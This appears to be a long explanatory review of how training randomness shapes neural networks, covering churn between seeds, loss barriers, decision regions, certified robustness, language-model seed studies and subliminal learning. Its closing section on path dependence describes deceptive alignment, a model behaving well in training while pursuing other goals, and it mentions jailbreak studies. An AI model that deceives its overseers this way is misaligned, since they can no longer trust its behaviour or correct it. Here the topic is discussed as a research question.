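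Averaging predictions had a similar effect. Two averages of five networks each disagreed on 4.1% of test images, and two averages of 20 networks each disagreed on 2.0%. Most of the disagreement between seeds is therefore random variation around a boundary that the training recipe determines. The seeds did not produce a few distinct kinds of solution, which would have persisted in the averages.

### When training is most sensitive

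In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training small differences between networks grow. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 up to some point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training on identical batches in the same order, with all other randomness removed. They then measured the training loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which this loss rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same low-loss region of weight space.

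Kwok and colleagues found that, at the very start of training, changing a single weight or making a change of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier.

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, which would create a barrier between them even though they behave identically. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed. Kwok and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that a better matching method would find an alignment theirs missed.

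Early in training, both random changes in all directions and changes along the gradient of a training batch caused barriers. This fits with the training Jacobian, which showed that differences grew along some directions and stayed almost the same along those in the bulk. A random change nearly always has components along both kinds of direction, so part of it can grow while another part survives in the same network.

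Summers and Dinneen had instead concluded that the start of training is not especially sensitive to randomness. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies still varied almost as much as when it differed from the beginning.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once and then kept everything else identical, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness differ at every remaining step, a much larger disturbance overall. The experiments also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still predict different labels for individual images. A network may settle early into one low-loss region while the exact position of its boundary remains undetermined for much longer. The early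 period matters most for random starting weights, because those weights differ at the start of training.

Kwok and colleagues also found that training was more stable with a wider and shallower network, larger batches, or a slower initial increase in the learning rate. Even combining the wide network with the slower increase did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. Adam and weight decay made training less stable. Weight decay can therefore both reduce and increase the seed's influence, because it shrinks starting values that receive no training signal but may also help small differences in the other weights grow.

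Networks that started from pretrained weights were generally more stable than those that started from random weights, but longer pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT, an older language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and trained each on several language tasks. On two tasks, which test whether one text supports or answers another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when they trained it on mathematics problems. Two users who adapt the same released model may therefore end up with different behaviour even though most of their starting weights were the same.

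### Evidence about leftover weights

Katzir and Elovici did not compare their networks' weights before and after training. Their experiments show that networks with different starting weights learn different boundaries, but this would also happen if training amplified tiny differences in those weights. The same is true of the reproducibility scores. Neither study shows whether two networks whose starting weights differed by a single bit would have agreed more than the networks it tested.

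The one-bit experiments separate the two causes, at least on test images, because any starting values that survive training are practically the same in both runs. If surviving values caused much of the churn, entirely new weights should produce clearly more churn than a one-bit change. For the 14-layer network, they produced only 0.1 percentage points more, so amplification alone can explain nearly all of that network's churn.

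The linear model, by contrast, has a convex loss, with no separate valleys, and Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit differences stayed vanishingly small throughout training. Yet linear models with different starting weights still disagreed on 0.5% of test images. Since nothing amplified the differences, this churn must come from traces of the starting weights that training had not removed. The effect is small even in a linear model. Changing all the sources of randomness together raised churn to 5.5%, so most of it came from the data order, the augmentation or the arithmetic.

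The results for the network with one convolutional layer and the MNIST network are harder to interpret. In both, new starting weights caused roughly twice as much churn as a one-bit change. The difference could come from starting values that survived training, or from one-bit differences that had not grown to full size when training ended. Keeping the starting weights fixed and changing only the data order would help distinguish these explanations. If that caused as much churn as new weights did, surviving values would not be needed to explain the difference. Summers and Dinneen report no such comparison for these two networks.

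Test images are also a poor way to detect most of what survives of the starting weights, because the bulk that Belrose and Scherlis found affected predictions mainly on unusual inputs such as white noise. A better test would measure churn on noise or on inputs off the data subspace, both for networks whose starting weights differ by one bit and for networks with new starting weights. Networks in the first group should agree with each other much more than those in the second if leftover weights matter most on such inputs, but the two groups should disagree about equally if amplification of small differences dominates there too.

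Even this test would be imperfect, because the effect of frozen weights also depends on the trained weights around them. High churn after one-bit changes would show that the frozen values do not determine the label by themselves, but they could still influence it.

### Decision regions before and after training

If the boundary among natural images were mostly left over from the random starting weights, trained and untrained networks should have decision regions of similar shape. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) compare the two in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They join four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop, using paths that keep this label, and then try to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the label's region. Their program divides the surface into smaller and smaller pieces and moves any corner that has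 the wrong label. A hole through the region could make such a surface impossible, just as a soap film cannot close a loop around a pole without touching the pole.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 6,000 loops in six trained ImageNet classifiers and could fill every loop with a surface that stayed within one label's region. The regions therefore seem to have no large holes, at a resolution of about half a brightness level per pixel. In an artificial region with a known hole, the method detected the hole when it was at least as large as this resolution and missed it when it was smaller. Other labels may still be nearby, since the surface can bend around small patches of them.

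For the comparison with untrained networks, they used a convolutional network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with two seeds:

| Network | Loops filled | Typical number of pieces | Share of initial surface with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, seed 0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, seed 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Untrained, seed 0 | 394 of 770 | 64,564 | 6% |
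| Untrained, seed 1 | 483 of 750 | 60,690 | 7% |

The two trained networks resembled each other far more than either resembled an untrained one. Differences between loops were much larger than differences between seeds. Within a typical class, the hardest loop needed 30 to 40 times as many pieces as the easiest. Two networks with similar total numbers of pieces could still place their boundaries in different positions, as could networks with similar distances in the measurements by Paiton and colleagues.

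The comparison with untrained networks is less direct than it appears in the table. Before training, the network with seed 0 assigned all 10,000 test images to a single class, so there was no variety of regions to compare. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore subtracted each class's average score over the test images, which spread the predictions over many classes but also changed the decision regions. They say the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. In networks saved during training, the typical number of pieces did not change steadily. With seed 0, it fell from about 26,000 after one pass to 6,500 after three, then rose to about 16,000.

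The untrained network put every test image in the same class, so none of its boundaries separated one test image from another. Every boundary that separates them in the trained network must have formed or moved there during training. The starting weights could still have influenced where those boundaries ended up.

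## What can and cannot be predicted about a trained model

The random seed makes it uncertain what a network will do when the prediction is based only on its training recipe and data. The seed adds no uncertainty after training, because anyone with the final weights can run the network, and a trained classifier gives the same input the same label every time, except when the top scores are so close that rounding can change the label.

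Even someone who has a model's trained weights can observe only a small part of its behaviour. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ different images. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Language models also usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a study in which resampling the responses, at various levels of randomness, reversed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

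### Stable averages, unstable answers

Jordan argues that differences between seeds do almost no harm on inputs like the training data. Among his 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best and the worst differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test images, but the high scores were almost entirely luck with particular images. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Training many networks and keeping the best would therefore gain very little.

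Errors on different images are nearly independent from run to run. In one pair of photographs, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Independent errors would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. From this difference, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between seeds.

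He also derives the size of the spread for problems with two labels. The derivation assumes that networks are calibrated as a group: if a share q of them call a photograph a cat, then a share q of such photographs really are cats. A randomly chosen network then errs on these photographs with probability 2q(1 − q). For any single photograph, the variance of the error over seeds is q(1 − q), which is half of that. Adding up n independent photographs gives

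Var(test error) ≈ (average error) / 2n.

For an average error of 5% on 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-label problems that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

These predictions apply to averages. The training recipe does not determine whether a given network will correctly label the photograph that 36.2% of the networks get right. If two new networks are trained, there is about a 46% chance that one will get it right and the other wrong. The stable average is therefore of little use when a decision depends on that one image.

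Jordan found that the argument also fails when the test data come from a different source. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy at 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. He says the reason is unknown. One possibility is that many unfamiliar images depend on the same unconstrained feature, so a given network gets them right or wrong together. With the strings of parentheses, for example, a network that had learned to count marks gave every gap string the same wrong label.

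### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

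The paper's second example isolates the effect of random weights by fixing a random hidden layer and training only the output weights. When the network is large, any two draws of the hidden weights give practically the same error on ordinary inputs. But one can construct a small shift of the inputs that triples one network's error and hardly affects another's. The shift depends on the random weights of the network it targets, just as the slopes perpendicular to the data depend on the seed.

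Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation on brightened images was only 0.3 points, so the seed's effect depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do on the altered ones.

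Ten networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random initialisation of their last stage of training. On images from the four types of camera in the training data, two of these networks were about equally reliable at any given level of confidence. On images from a fifth type, their reliability differed markedly. A hospital with the fifth type of camera could not have used the usual test scores to distinguish between the two networks.

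### Proofs that hold for one network

One way round the limits of testing is to prove that a network's label stays the same throughout a small region. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, attempted this for ten small residual networks trained on MNIST from different seeds. For a test image x and a limit ε, the claim to prove is that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

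A program called a verifier computes bounds on the class scores over all such images at once. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Le and Cao allowed it five minutes for each of 100 test images per network. Their "certified robustness" percentages are the share of those images for which the verifier found a proof in time.

At ε = 0.007 the standard deviation over the ten seeds was 28.9 percentage points (28.8 in one passage), while accuracy varied by 0.057 points. Le and Cao also report a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst network, without saying at which ε. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The last column shows how well a network's number of proofs on the first 50 images predicted its number on the other 50:

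| Dataset | ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation over seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

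A developer who measures 80% on one MNIST network cannot promise a similar result for a retrained copy. Each proof still holds, but only for the network and image it concerns.

The MNIST figures probably exaggerate how much the networks differ in real robustness. If the verifier finds no proof, a harmful change may exist, or the verifier may have run out of time. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 is less than two of 255 brightness steps. A change that small would rarely fool an MNIST network, so many of the missing proofs probably come from networks that are hard to analyse. The average verified share also falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε. At a fixed ε, a variation of about 14% between seeds in the largest change the verifier can handle would therefore produce the spread of 28.9 points.

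Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy passed 99.4%, so the accuracies are similar by design. Any networks that reached that level sooner also trained for less time, which could account for part of the spread.

The effect is much weaker in the Mars results. For most values of ε, the measured standard deviation was 5 or 6 points, and it could be as high as 5 points if each network's outcome on each image were an independent coin toss.

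Le and Cao advise against simply choosing the seed with the most proofs, partly because its advantage may not carry over to new images. It would have carried over almost perfectly on MNIST, but it might not on the Mars images, where the correlation of 0.31 can't be distinguished from zero with only ten networks. They also point out that 11 published papers on certified robustness report improvements of at most 9.85 points, all without error bars. But those papers use methods designed to make networks more provably robust, and their results may vary less between seeds than those of Le and Cao's ordinary networks.

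### Language models from different seeds

The largest public comparison of seeds for current types of language model comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. It covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar for all seeds of a given size, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the training loss suddenly jumped. Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement by Cohen's kappa,

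κ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p₀ the share expected by chance. On school-level science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four equally common answers, p₀ is 25%, and κ = 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Agreement had peaked early in training, with κ at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that language models early in training mainly reproduce token frequencies, which are the same for every seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, find a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. The models first become more alike, then diverge sharply and finally converge again slowly, though smaller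 models never complete the last phase. Predictions converge more reliably for common tokens and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare tokens and words that carry content.

That pattern fits the idea that sparse data constrain a model less, but it does not show that what remains of the starting weights after training determines the model's behavior where data are sparse. In PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, and the study does not separate their effects.

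A small average effect can hide variation between seeds in language models too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models trained with the same standard recipe but different seeds scored between 54.0 and 54.5 on a broad set of tasks, but differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The study was evaluating an extra stage of training. Its apparent effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so an experiment with one seed could have shown either a small harm or a small benefit.

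Much less is known about unwanted behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that earlier collections of models trained with different seeds include none trained to refuse requests. It cites Fraser and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's overall harmfulness shifted with the seed used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), even though the fine-tuning data were harmless. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across fine-tuning seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

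### Runs that share a pretrained start

Fine-tuning usually begins from already trained weights, so many models share the same starting weights. Suppose everyone fine-tunes the trained model A from the two-weight example on new targets for the input (2, 1). Every copy will still output 1.5 on (1, −2), whatever its fine-tuning seed, whereas copies of model B fine-tuned the same way will output −1.9. The copies of each model agree on this output even though no data ever determined it.

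D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy always lay between 96.0% and 96.5%. The task did not require the models' preferences for "he" or "she" to follow the actual share of women in each profession, but the correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so comparing fine-tunings of a single pretrained model would have revealed only part of that range.

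A shared start also seems to produce shared mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 networks, trained from scratch, with 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger image network pretrained on 300 million images. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The last column divides the share of images on which two networks disagree by their average error rate:

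| Network and test images | Accuracy | Disagreement | Disagreement / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

BiT networks disagree less partly because they make fewer errors, but they also disagree less per error. Their shared starting weights are a natural explanation, but BiT's different size and far larger amount of training data could also contribute. Only new pretraining runs could separate these causes.

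Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also produce different results. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. On images with very low contrast, accuracy varied more between seeds for the BiT networks than for the ResNet-50 networks, by 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

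Models with the same starting weights can also pass traits to each other through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In one experiment, a language model with an induced preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different pretrained weights. The same dependence on shared starting weights appeared in small MNIST classifiers, where those weights were random.

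A short calculation suggests why the start matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and let the teacher, after acquiring its trait, have weights θ₀ + v, where v is small. On an input x their outputs differ by about J(x)v, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

Δθ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) v,

and the component of this step along v has the same sign as v · Δθ = η |J(x)v|², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher's output therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction v, and usually moves it some way along v. Any behaviour that depends on v can come along. In a network with a different start, other weights do the same jobs, so a step that imitates the teacher on number sequences has no particular reason to change how the network responds to questions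 about animals.

The calculation covers only small steps and direct imitation of outputs, while the language models learned from sampled text. But it shows that inspecting the training data is not always enough to predict what a model will learn. One may also need to know whether the model that wrote the data started from the same weights.

### Disagreement between seeds as a gauge

Training several networks from scratch and comparing their labels is the most direct way to find inputs that a recipe leaves open. If a share p_c of M networks gives an input the label c, the share of pairs that disagree on it is

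M/(M − 1) · (1 − Σ p_c²).

When three of five networks choose A for an input and two choose B, six of the ten pairs of networks disagree, which is a fraction of 5/4 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.6. The churn is the average of this fraction over many inputs.

A few networks trained from different seeds can agree by chance. If 10% of seeds lead to a different label for an input, five networks will all give the usual label with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 networks, the probability is 12%. It takes about 300 training runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that one seed in a hundred produces, and that many runs is infeasible for a large language model.

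Comparing labels also discards information, because two networks can agree on a label while one is nearly certain and the other nearly undecided. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, therefore compare the gap between the two class scores. They measure roughly what share of the test set they must discount before the distribution of a network's gaps matches that of an average run. They use this share to decide how many runs an ensemble needs to be representative.

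Their method is also limited, because it pools the gaps without recording which input produced each one. If one network outputs 1 and −1 on two inputs and another outputs −1 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the networks disagree on both labels. Finding unconstrained inputs requires comparing the networks' outputs on each input.

If two networks disagree about an image's label, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong label. On ObjectNet, two BiT networks gave the same label to 74.7% of the images, but their average accuracy was only 52.0%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 22.7% of them. For the ResNet-50 networks, which did not share a pretrained starting point, the minimum was 23.2%.

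If networks were calibrated as a group, as Jordan's derivation assumes, their disagreement would equal the error rate, and one could estimate accuracy without labels. In D'Amour and colleagues' figures, disagreement was lower than the error rate even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The estimate would have overstated accuracy in all four cases in the table, by the most points on the unfamiliar photographs.

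Networks trained from different seeds can agree on a wrong label because they all learned the same misleading pattern from the data. They can also agree where the data don't determine the label, as they would in the toy problem f = x + c·z if training always started from c = 0. Agreement across seeds shows that the training recipe and the data together determine the label, but not how much each contributes.

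D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining with new seeds as a conservative test. Differences between the resulting models prove that the training recipe leaves something undetermined, but it may do so even when the models agree. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the distribution of the starting weights as well would expose more of these gaps. For models that start from the same pretrained weights, the comparison would have to include new pretraining runs.

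### Path dependence and AI safety

Jordan's argument that seeds are nearly interchangeable does not cover the cases that most concern AI safety researchers, which are rare and differ from the training data. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains this concern and defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Variation between seeds is one of several forms of path dependence.

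One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. If small details of training decide whether this happens, two laboratories using nearly the same training procedure could end up with one safe model and one unsafe one, and test scores might not distinguish them. Nobody has shown that goals vary between seeds in this way, but something similar happened on a tiny scale in the parentheses experiment, where models with near-perfect scores behaved in opposite ways on the gap strings.

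Strong path dependence would also have advantages. According to the essay, properties that form early would tend to persist, so developers could inspect a model halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect their findings and corrections to hold in the finished model. With weak path dependence, different training runs would produce similar models, but later training might erase the properties found in an early inspection. The essay takes no position on which case is closer to the truth.

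Readers have offered evidence for both weak and strong path dependence, the degree to which a training result depends on the seed or on earlier training. One points out that induction heads, components that continue patterns found earlier in a text, form at about the same point in training in models of many sizes, which suggests weak path dependence. Others cite fine-tuning experiments in which seeds or earlier training strongly affected the result. One commenter suggests that path dependence differs between training methods, so developers could partly choose how much they get. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues support this suggestion, since wider networks and a slower increase in the learning rate improved stability.

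The essay does not settle whether a model halfway through training predicts the finished model better than a different run does. PolyPythias allows a rough comparison. After 10,000 steps, 7% of the way through training, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers (κ ≈ 0.5) about as well as two finished models from different seeds agreed with each other. At that stage, inspecting the model would have predicted its final answers no better than inspecting a finished model from another seed. Later in training, each model moved closer to its own final answers, while agreement between seeds stayed the same. The models had at most 410 million weights and were answering multiple-choice questions, so these results don't show whether goals in far larger models settle at a similar point in training.
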